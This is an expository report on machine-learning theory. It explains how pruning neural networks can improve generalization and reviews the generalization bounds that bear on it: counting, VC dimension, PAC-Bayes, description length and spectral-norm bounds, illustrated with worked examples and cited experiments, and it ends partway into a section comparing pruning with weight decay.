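# Why pruning can improve generalization in neural networks, and what the existing bounds cover

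## What pruning does, and what a generalization bound says

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying numbers by weights, adding the products, and repeating this layer by layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero and keeps them there. Engineers have pruned networks since the 1980s, mostly to save memory and computing time. They can often remove 80 to 90 percent of the weights without adding mistakes on new data. Sometimes the pruned network makes fewer mistakes than the dense network, the same network with no weights removed.

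A mask records which weights stay. It has one entry per weight, 1 for keep and 0 for remove, and the pruned network uses the entry-by-entry product of weights and mask, written $W \odot m$. For a layer with four inputs and two neurons (one row per neuron), this might look as follows:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.5&0.1&0.4\\-0.2&0.05&0.7&-0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad m=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W\odot m=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.5&0&0.4\\0&0&0.7&0\end{pmatrix}$$

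The mask removes the four weights with the smallest absolute values. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, here 0.5, and the keep rate $p$ is the fraction that remains. Usage varies between papers, and *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) uses "sparsity" for the fraction that remains.

### The choices that define a pruning method

Most methods prune after training, when the weights already contain information about the task. Others remove weights gradually during training. Pruning before training saves the compute needed to train the dense network, but the method must choose among weights that still have their random initial values.

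Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, and random pruning removes weights regardless of their values. Gradient-based rules measure how much the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) depends on each weight. SNIP, for example, scores each weight by the absolute value of the product of the weight and its gradient, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 8 scores 0.4, and a weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.09, so SNIP would remove the larger weight first, while magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one first.

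How much of a network can be pruned without losing accuracy depends on the pruning rule and on when it is applied. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues compared several methods on VGG-16, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Before training, random pruning kept full accuracy up to 20 percent sparsity and SNIP up to 59 percent. Magnitude pruning after training kept it up to 93.1 percent. They then shuffled the masks at random within each layer. Shuffling lowered accuracy for masks made after training but not for those made before, so the rules used before training had contributed only a good choice of how much to remove from each layer.

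A method can remove single weights, or it can remove whole groups, such as a neuron or a convolutional filter (a small grid of weights that a layer slides across an image). Removing groups is called structured pruning. In the matrix above, it might delete the second row, whose absolute values add up to 1.25, compared with 1.9 for the first. The sparsity is again 0.5, but the large weight of 0.7 is also removed. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) explains that structured pruning leaves a smaller ordinary matrix that runs faster on standard hardware, while scattered zeros often need special hardware or software to bring any speedup. High sparsity is harder to reach with structured pruning. A compromise, which *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) classes as semi-structured, puts two zeros in every block of four weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can exploit.

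Removing weights usually lowers accuracy somewhat at first. The surviving weights can then be retrained while the removed weights stay at zero. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) describes three ways to do this. Fine-tuning continues from the final weights at a small, constant learning rate (the size of each training step). Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values from earlier in training and repeats the learning-rate schedule from that point. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights and repeats only the schedule.

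### Iterative magnitude pruning

One-shot pruning reaches the target sparsity in a single cut. Iterative magnitude pruning gets there in rounds, and usually preserves accuracy at higher sparsity. Much of the evidence on generalization comes from this procedure:

1. Draw the initial weights at random and store a copy. Set every entry of the mask to 1.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Among the weights that remain, remove a fixed fraction $r$ with the smallest absolute values, typically 20 percent, and update the mask.
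4. Rewind. Depending on the variant, this means returning the surviving weights to their stored initial values, returning them to their values from an early point in training, or resetting only the learning rate.
5. Train again, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the network reaches the desired sparsity.

After $i$ rounds, the keep rate is $p=(1-r)^i$. With $r=0.2$, three rounds leave 51 percent of the weights, ten leave about 11 percent, and twenty leave about 1 percent. Ten rounds also require eleven complete training runs. With learning-rate rewinding, the surviving weights carry over through all eleven, so a comparison with a dense network trained once varies both the number of weights and the amount of training.

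Frankle and Carbin introduced the variant that returns to the initial weights. They were looking for "winning tickets", which are sparse subnetworks that match the dense network when trained alone from their original initial weights. They found them in small image classifiers, at 10 to 20 percent of the original size or less. The initial values mattered as well as the mask. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a ticket with 21 percent of the weights kept was half a percentage point less accurate when trained from new random weights than from its original ones.

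In larger networks, resetting the weights to their initial values often failed, so researchers rewound them to an early stage of training instead. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, showed that resetting large networks to their initial weights can work if the training method is stable enough. They also argued that iterative pruning could not have found the known tickets without first training the dense network. This is consistent with the later view of Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), who judge in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that tickets exist broadly but that looking for them before training has not become a practical method.

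### Training error, test error and the gap between them

Training error is the fraction of the training examples that a network gets wrong. Test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong, which researchers estimate using examples held back from training. The generalization gap is test error minus training error.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) show how far apart the two errors can be. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Then they trained the same kind of network on labels drawn by coin flip, which have no relation to the images.

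| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test error | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Generalization gap | 1.7 points | 50.1 points |

Both networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so training error alone cannot tell learning from memorizing.

A network can have a small gap and a large error. A ten-class network pruned until it only guesses has 90 percent error on both the training data and new data, so its gap is zero. Pruning changes the gap and the test error by the same amount only when training error stays the same. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, the dense networks and nearly all the winning tickets reached 100 percent training accuracy by the end of training, so the tickets' higher test accuracy also meant a smaller gap.

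### The general form of a bound

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on test error, or on the gap, computed without looking at test data. Most have the form

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\frac{\text{complexity}}{n^{a}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the power $a$ is usually ½. The theorems differ mainly in what they count as complexity. One of the simplest versions appears in Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Before seeing any data, one spreads a total probability of 1 over all the classifiers that training might produce, giving classifier $h$ the share $P(h)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

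$$\text{test error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If a code fixed in advance can describe the trained network in $b$ bits, we can take $P(h)=2^{-b}$. With 10,000 bits, 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.26, so a network with no training errors has a test error of at most 26 percent. Four times as many examples would halve that figure. Pruning interests people who prove bounds because a network with fewer weights may need a shorter description.

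"With high probability" refers to the random draw of the training set. If the training set is unrepresentative, the inequality may fail. At $\delta=0.05$, it fails for at most 5% of training sets drawn from the same source.

Dziugaite and Roy used a different measure of complexity, taken from PAC-Bayes bounds. These apply to a network whose weights receive random noise each time it makes a prediction. Complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of weights after training and one fixed before training. For the true labels, this divergence was 5,144. The square-root formula gives $\sqrt{5144/(2\times 55{,}000)}\approx 0.22$, and adding the noisy network's training error of 2.8 percent yields a bound of about 24 percent. A sharper form of the theorem, in which the power $a$ comes closer to 1 when training error is near zero, lowered the bound to 16.1 percent, which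 held with probability 0.965. The noisy network's measured test error was 3.4 percent, so the bound was almost five times too high, but still informative.

For the random labels, the distance was 201,131, and the same square root comes to 1.35. A bound of 135 percent is vacuous, meaning it gives no information, since an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. The bound had to be vacuous here because the network had learned nothing that carried over to new images.

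Bounds that depend only on the architecture are vacuous much more often. The VC dimension, a classical complexity measure, is the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is typically at least as large as the number of weights, and the resulting bounds stay above 100 percent until the number of examples is about as large as the VC dimension. On MNIST, a first layer of 72 neurons is already too large, because connecting them to 784 pixels takes 56,448 weights and there are only 55,000 images. The best known upper limit on the VC dimension of Dziugaite and Roy's 600-neuron network was 26 million.

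Other bounds use the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If an image of a 7 gets a score of 5.0 for "7" and 3.5 for "1", the next highest, its margin is 1.5. A negative margin means the network misclassified the example. A margin bound replaces training error with the fraction of training examples whose margin is below some threshold $\gamma$, and divides the complexity term by $\gamma$, so confident classifications make the bound smaller. Doubling every weight in a last layer without bias terms doubles every margin but changes no prediction, so the complexity term has to grow with the size of the weights. Bounds of this type date back to Peter Bartlett's work in the late 1990s and depend more on the size of the weights than on their number. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated the best versions available in 2017 on networks trained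 in the ordinary way and found that these too were vacuous.

The bounds have improved since then. Wilson cites a 2022 result that, with 95 percent probability, a network with millions of weights has a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6 percent. For language models, loss is usually measured in bits per token, and a bound is vacuous if it is no better than guessing uniformly from the vocabulary, which gives 15.62 bits for GPT-2 Small. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features inside the model instead of weights. It reports a bound of 14.84 bits with a calibration sample of 200,000, but a vacuous 20.11 bits with a sample of 32,000.

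An error bound proves that a pruned network's error is small only if the bound itself is sufficiently low. Being smaller than the dense network's bound is not enough, and it also doesn't prove that the pruned network has the smaller error. For example, the pruned network could have a bound of 10 percent and a true error of 5 percent, while the dense network has a bound of 20 percent and a true error of 2 percent.

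### Why it is odd that pruning should help

In the traditional account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases. Models that are too small miss real patterns, while models that are too large fit noise in the training set. On this account, pruning an oversized network should reduce its test error.

Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples, and the curve behaves differently for them. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained networks of increasing width on 4,000 MNIST images in ten classes. Test error followed the U up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit every training example. This threshold was about 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden neurons. Beyond it, test error fell again. They named the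 full curve double descent. In a simpler model with 10,000 images, the classifier at the threshold was useless, but much larger ones did better than the best small one.

They argue that at the threshold barely one solution fits the data, and it has to be contorted. A larger model has many solutions that fit, and training tends to find a smooth one with small coefficients. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 reduced the scaled size of the coefficients from about 695 to about 159.

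The peak may matter little in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that ordinary regularization, such as stopping training early, tends to remove it, and that it generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size. A well-known demonstration of the peak, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces, used training data in which 15 percent of the labels were wrong. But larger networks often generalize better whether or not the peak appears. Wilson adds that larger networks can, after training, compress into less memory than smaller ones, and that some recent bounds get tighter as the number of weights grows.

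Pruning large networks to a range of sparsities improves their generalization. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, point out that this contradicts the idea that larger networks generalize better. Frankle and Carbin had measured the effect in 2018. On MNIST, test accuracy rose by a little over 0.3 percentage points with 13.5 percent of the weights kept, and returned to the dense network's level at 3.6 percent. Three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gained at most 3.3 to 3.5 points. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, describe the typical accuracy curve as a hill that rises slightly at low sparsity, stays level over a long range, and then drops quickly.

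Pruning probably doesn't improve generalization as a general rule, since the gain appears only in some settings. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, randomly chosen subnetworks got worse the sparser they were. When Renda and colleagues pruned in one shot at modest sparsity, learning-rate rewinding typically beat the dense network, but fine-tuning and weight rewinding only matched it. Whether pruning helps therefore depends on the method, the sparsity and, as Jin and colleagues found, how many of the training labels are wrong.

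Researchers have proposed several explanations, which do not all exclude one another:

- With fewer weights, a network has less capacity to fit accidents of the training set, an idea that a simple counting calculation makes precise.
- Pruning keeps the weights small or close to their starting values, which may also account for "sparse double descent", where test error rises, falls and rises again as sparsity grows.
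- Removing weights disturbs the network like noise, and training then settles in a flat minimum, a solution whose loss rises little when the weights change slightly.
- Iterative pruning trains the network for longer, and at high sparsity it keeps the network from fitting wrongly labelled examples.

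## The view that fewer weights mean less overfitting

The oldest explanation is that a network with too many weights fits chance patterns in its training data, so removing the spare weights should reduce its errors on new data. This explanation dates from when networks had a few thousand weights, often fewer than the number of training examples. Two theories support it, VC dimension and minimum description length, and both lead to bounds that shrink as pruning removes weights.

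### The evidence from 1990 to 2015

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) started from the traditional view that, for a fixed amount of data, a network with too many weights generalizes poorly. They measured complexity by the number of non-zero free parameters, which they called a "time-honored (albeit inexact)" measure, and looked for the parameters whose removal would raise the training error least.

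Their score for each parameter, its saliency, comes from a Taylor expansion of the training error around the trained weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the first-order term vanishes. Ignoring interactions between weights, and all terms above second order, leaves

$$s_k=\tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight and $h_{kk}$ is the curvature of the error along it. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400 has a saliency of 2, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of 1, so the method removes the larger weight first.

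They tried this on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 free parameters, using about 9,300 training images and 3,350 test images. After retraining, the squared error on both sets stayed almost the same until about 60 percent of the parameters were gone, so pruning did no harm here but didn't help either. In an earlier network with 10,000 parameters, they used the saliencies to choose a whole layer to remove, which held half of the parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50 percent on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits.

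Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, say more bluntly that without weight elimination, overfitting and poor generalization will result. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for the interactions between weights that Optimal Brain Damage ignores. Each time it removes a weight, it also calculates how to adjust the others, so the network does not need retraining. On the three MONK's problems, small artificial tasks built on logical rules, it used 14, 15 and 4 weights where the best earlier networks used 58, 39 and 39, but it only matched their accuracy. On NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, they cut the weights from 5,546 to 1,560, and the test error fell about 11 percent, from 5,259 to 4,701. But they retrained NETtalk partway through, so extra training may account for some of the drop.

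A follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993), *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, avoids that problem. They trained a 64-weight network on 1,000 examples from two overlapping classes. Pruning with Optimal Brain Surgeon, without retraining, lowered the test error until 22 weights had been removed. It also improved a network that they had stopped training at its lowest test error, with the best result after removing 17 weights. Optimal Brain Damage, with retraining after each removal, did not consistently lower the test error in either case. Hassibi and colleagues suggest that retraining made the network fit the noise in the training set again.

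This is probably the best early evidence that removing weights can by itself improve generalization. But the number of weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the two methods produced networks of the same size with different test errors.

Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to much larger networks in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained each network, removed its small weights, and retrained the remaining weights.

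| Network and data | Weights before | Weights after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 267,000 | 22,000 | 1.64% | 1.59% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 431,000 | 36,000 | 0.80% | 0.77% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50% | 31.34% |

The gains amount to only five of the 10,000 MNIST test images for one network and three for the other. Han and colleagues offered the overfitting explanation when commenting on two points of an accuracy curve that lay slightly above the dense network's accuracy. They wrote that they believed pruning had found the right capacity, but they did not test this. Training AlexNet took 75 hours and retraining it took another 173, so the pruned network had also trained for more than three times as long. Jin and colleagues later separated the effects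 of longer training and reduced capacity by repeating the extra training without removing any weights, and by making networks narrower instead of sparser.

### VC dimension and description length

For example, straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. If three points do not all lie on one line, a line can split them into two classes in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen ways.

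VC dimension makes it possible to count networks with real-valued weights. There are infinitely many such networks, but two that give the same answers on all $n$ training examples have the same training error, so it is enough to count the possible sets of answers. With two classes there are at most $2^n$. If the VC dimension $d$ is smaller than $n$, there are at most $(en/d)^d$. For 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of 1,000, this bound is about $2^{7{,}087}$, compared with $2^{50{,}000}$ possible labelings. The networks therefore cannot produce most labelings, and a fit to the real labels would rarely happen by chance.

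In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved bounds for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. The largest VC dimension possible with $D$ weights and $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of $DL\log(D/L)$ and $DL\log D$. At a given depth, removing nine-tenths of the weights in advance therefore lowers this maximum by a factor of roughly ten.

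If training also decides which weights to keep, the family is larger because it includes every possible mask. For this case, *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) gives an upper bound of order $kL\log(ek)+k\log(ed_0)$, where $k$ is the number of kept weights, $L$ the number of layers, and $d_0$ the number of inputs. The bound does not depend on the size of the dense network's hidden layers, because $k$ weights can involve at most $k$ hidden neurons and neurons within a layer are interchangeable. Even so, 10,000 kept weights in five layers give $kL=50{,}000$ before multiplying by the logarithm, which is too large for 50,000 examples to yield a useful guarantee.

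Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen developed in the 1970s and 1980s, measures complexity in bits. Suppose two people have the same 50,000 images, and one wants to send the other their labels, each "cat" or "dog". Sending the labels directly takes 50,000 bits. The sender could instead send a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe, plus a list of the 500 images it gets wrong, which takes about 4,000 more. The message is then about 36,000 bits shorter, which would be very unlikely if the labels had nothing to do with the images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that a classifier is unlikely to encode random labels if it takes far fewer bits to describe than there are examples.

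The two people must agree on the code beforehand. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) defines a description language as a function that assigns each classifier a string of symbols. The code should also be prefix-free, meaning that no string is the beginning of another, so the receiver knows where each description ends. Pruning can shorten the description because the sender only has to transmit the surviving weights and their positions. Rounding the weights shortens it too. Le Cun and colleagues reasoned in 1990 that a network with a short description "presumably has extracted the essence of the data".

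### The counting bound

Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks, $M$, is finite. If each network gets the same share, $P(h)=1/M$, Wilson's bound becomes one based on the number of networks. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives this bound in three steps.

1. Fix one network before seeing the data. It gets each training example right or wrong, like $n$ flips of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training error is lower than its test error by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
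2. Training chooses a network after seeing the data, and tends to choose one whose training error is low partly by luck. To be safe, the inequality must hold for all $M$ possible networks at once. The probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This is the union bound.
3. Set this sum equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $M$ networks then satisfies

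$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Seldin's example of a program that predicts from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or odd date shows why selection matters. There are $2n$ students, and the program may choose any of the $2^{2n}$ possible tables of answers. After seeing $n$ students, it can pick a table that is right for all of them. But at least half of the students are unseen, and it can only guess for them, so its expected error is at least 25 percent. The counting bound gives 83 percent, which is loose but is enough to show that the perfect training score means little.

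Now take a network of $D=1{,}000{,}000$ weights, trained on 50,000 examples. Pruning keeps $k$ weights, and each kept weight has one of $2^8=256$ values, so it takes 8 bits to store. If the data decide which weights to keep, then

$$M=\binom{D}{k}\,2^{8k},\qquad \ln M=\ln\binom{D}{k}+8k\ln 2.$$

The first term of the logarithm counts masks and the second counts values. Natural logarithms measure information in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The table omits the confidence term, which adds only 3 nats at $\delta=0.05$.

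| Sparsity | Nats for values | Nats for mask | Gap bound, mask chosen from data | Gap bound, mask fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 5,545,177 | 0 | 7.45 | 7.45 |
| 90% | 554,518 | 325,076 | 2.97 | 2.35 |
| 99% | 55,452 | 55,996 | 1.06 | 0.745 |
| 99.9% | 5,545 | 7,903 | 0.367 | 0.235 |

A bound above 1 on the gap between test and training error is vacuous, because the gap can't exceed 1. The dense network's bound is 7.45, and it would still be 2.63 if each weight were stored in a single bit. With a mask chosen from the data, the bound is still slightly above 1 at 99 percent sparsity, but at 99.9 percent, test error exceeds training error by at most 37 percentage points.

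The bound depends only on the number of candidate classifiers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that a short list of very complicated classifiers gets the same guarantee as an equally short list of simple ones. Sparse networks do well in the table because there are fewer of them.

Pruning the digit network from 1990 tightened the bound on its generalization gap but barely changed its measured test error. Assuming 8 bits per parameter, the bound falls from 0.88 to 0.64 when 1,500 parameters, chosen using the data, are removed.

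### What the mask costs

At 99 percent sparsity, encoding the positions of the kept weights takes as many bits as encoding their values. For small keep rates $p$, each position takes about $\log_2(e/p)$ bits, which is 8.1 bits at $p=0.01$ and 11.4 bits at $p=0.001$.

A generalization bound must account for the choice of mask when the mask is chosen from the data, because choosing it is a form of learning. If all the weight values were frozen and training could only decide which 10,000 of the million to keep, there would be about $2^{80{,}785}$ possible masks, but only $2^{50{,}000}$ ways to sort the 50,000 training examples into two classes. By this count, training could in principle memorize every label just by choosing the mask.

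A random mask carries no information about the labels. Once it has been drawn, only the $2^{8k}$ networks with that mask are left to choose from. For each possible mask, the bound fails on at most 5 percent of training sets, so it also fails at most 5 percent of the time when the mask is drawn at random. The bound therefore needs no extra term for the choice of mask. The same is true for magnitude pruning of the random initial weights. SNIP also prunes before training, but it does need an extra term because it chooses the mask using gradients computed from training examples.

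Using the data to choose from a limited set of options adds little to the bound's complexity term. Keeping the best of 100 random masks adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, and choosing how many of the million weights to keep adds at most about 14 nats. The mask adds its full term only when the data could have picked any mask.

A mask fixed before seeing the data adds nothing to the bound on the gap between training and test error, but it can still give a worse bound on the test error if it leaves a higher training error. Suppose that at 99.9 percent sparsity a random mask leaves 20 percent training error and a mask chosen using the data leaves 2 percent. The bounds on test error are then about 44 and 39 percent. Another option is to choose the mask using half of the examples and apply the bound to the other half, for which the mask counts as fixed beforehand. But halving $n$ increases the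 rest of the gap bound. At 99 percent sparsity the gap bound is 1.05, almost exactly what it was without the split, and at 99.9 percent it falls slightly, from 0.37 to 0.33.

The mask adds to the compressed size of real networks too. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, pruned LeNet-5 to 1.5 percent of its 431,000 weights and stored each remaining value in 4 bits. The values take up about 3.2 of the 8.1 KiB, and most of the rest records their positions. Because the network also tolerated small random changes to its weights, they could reduce the effective size to 6.23 KiB, which gave an error bound of 46 percent. On ImageNet, they pruned a small network called MobileNet by 67 percent and obtained a bound of 96.5 percent, which is still somewhat informative because guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9 percent.

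### The objection from larger networks

Belkin and colleagues found that beyond the interpolation threshold, larger networks generalize better. They should generalize worse if extra weights caused overfitting. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the data.

This objection mostly does not apply to the experiments of the early 1990s. The digit network had fewer than 3,000 parameters for 9,300 images, and the follow-up to Optimal Brain Surgeon used 64 weights for 1,000 examples. For networks of that size, the traditional U-shaped curve is a reasonable guide. AlexNet had 61 million weights for about 1.2 million images, and the argument from 1990 needs further support to apply to it.

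Defenders of the link between simplicity and generalization reply that the number of weights is the wrong measure of capacity. The bound depends on the length of a trained network's description, which can be short even if the network has many weights. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this argument and notes that such bounds can be informative for models with many more parameters than data points.

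Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, provide the strongest support for this reply. They started from random initial weights and, instead of pruning, let training move the weights only along a limited number of random directions. A short list of numbers, one for each direction, then describes the full network. The directions add nothing to the length of this description because they do not depend on the data. They described a LeNet-5 in 0.38 KB, which lowered the MNIST error bound to 11.6 percent. A dense network can therefore have a much shorter description than the heavily pruned LeNet-5 of Zhou and colleagues.

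Lotfi and colleagues also compared two networks with 500,000 weights each, one convolutional and one fully connected. The convolutional network compressed further on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but lost this advantage on images with shuffled pixels. With shuffled labels, both networks became so hard to compress that every bound was vacuous. The number of weights was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences.

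Pruning experiments support the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Pruning half the weights barely reduced training accuracy in any version, even when every label was random. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster in networks that had memorized more random labels.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reply, which is that their own bounds were still stronger for smaller models, although larger ones tend to generalize better. They suggested that better compression methods might reverse this, and Wilson, a co-author, later reported that this had happened. To get the 16.6 percent bound for CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues first trained on part of the data and counted only the description of what changed afterwards. Without this step the bound is 58.2 percent, which they consider more informative because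 it covers everything the network learned.

In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Nong and Ledent (2026) bound the generalization gap by a quantity that grows with the square root of the number of non-zero weights.

Measuring simplicity by description length instead of the number of weights preserves the link between simplicity and generalization, but it weakens the case that pruning causes the improvement. If a dense network and its pruned version give the same answers, they have the same test error, and the pruned network's short description explains the success of both. Pruning then only reveals how simple the dense network already was. To do better, the pruned network must answer some new examples differently and be right on more of them than the dense network is. Counting networks does not explain why that should happen.

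## The view that pruning keeps weights small or close to their starting values

A network with many weights can still compute a simple function if the weights are small. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, which reduces the total size of the weights and might thereby improve generalization. A related idea is that pruning keeps the weights close to their initial values.

### Why small weights limit overfitting

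Suppose a network has a single output, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". Two training images, one of a cat and one of a dog, are a distance of 0.5 apart in pixel values. To output at least 1 for the cat and at most -1 for the dog, the network must change its output by at least 2 over that distance, which takes a slope of at least 4. A network whose slope never exceeds 3 can't do this. Similar images usually have the same true label, so a network with gentle slopes can fit true labels. Fitting random labels takes steeper slopes because they often differ between similar images.

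A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. For one layer, before any ReLU, it equals the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The 2-by-4 matrix from the start of the report has a spectral norm of 1.15. Removing the four smallest of its eight weights lowers the norm by only 4 percent, to 1.10. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on the slope of the whole network.

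### The spectral-norm margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this reasoning into a bound. For a network with weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma+\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert_2\,R_A}{\gamma\,n}\,\ln d_{\max}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

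$$R_A=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The terms are as follows:

- $\widehat R_\gamma$ is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less.
- $\lVert X\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all $n$ training inputs. If every input has length $B$, then $\lVert X\rVert_2/n=B/\sqrt n$, so four times as many examples halve the term.
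- $d_{\max}$ is the largest width of any layer, including the input.
- $\rho_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearity in layer $i$, which is 1 for ReLU.
- $\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$.
- $M_i$ is a reference matrix, which one must choose before seeing the data. It can be zero, or the layer's initial weights.
- $\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}$ takes the incoming weights of each neuron, measures how far they are from the reference, and adds up these distances over the neurons.
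- $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, so the formula shows how the bound grows but does not give a percentage.

The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that each nonlinearity outputs zero when its input is zero. It holds for all weight matrices at once, including those with many zeros. The bound therefore needs no extra term for a pruned network's mask, even if the data determined which weights to keep.

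The proof uses the small weights to return to a counting argument. Suppose that $M_i=0$, that the lengths of a layer's rows add up to at most $a$, and that its inputs have a total length $b$. Then some combination of about $a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$ matrices, each with a single non-zero entry, approximates the layer's outputs on the training set with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$. After a suitable rescaling, a layer with $d$ inputs and $h$ neurons has only $2dh$ such matrices to choose from, one for each position and sign. Halving $a$ cuts the number of matrices needed to a quarter. A layer with small weights can therefore be approximated by a sparse one, even if none of its own weights is zero. Each later layer can multiply the error by at most its spectral norm, which gives the product in the bound.

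*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that used the raw margin without regard to the size of the weights would be invalid. Bartlett and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar in both cases, but after they divided by $R_A$ and the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. During training, the generalization gap also closely tracked the product of the spectral norms, but not the ordinary norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

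This makes the product a plausible measure of overfitting, but the bound is very loose. Nong and Ledent note that it grows exponentially with depth once the spectral norms exceed one. With 20 layers and a spectral norm of 1.5 in each, the product is about 3,300.

Width also affects the bound, although it appears explicitly only in a logarithm. In a network with five layers of 300 neurons and random weights scaled so that every spectral norm is 1, the row lengths in each layer sum to about 150, and the second factor of $R_A$ is about $5^{3/2}\times150\approx1{,}680$. With 50,000 inputs of length 1 and a margin threshold of 1, dividing by $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ gives 7.5, before including the logarithm and the hidden constants. The bound is therefore vacuous, even though these weights are small by most standards.

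### Pruning compared with weight decay

Weight decay is a more direct way to keep weights small. After each training step, it shrinks every weight by a small proportion, which has the same effect as adding a squared-norm penalty to the loss. If pruning helped only by making the weights smaller, weight decay should be able to help just as much.

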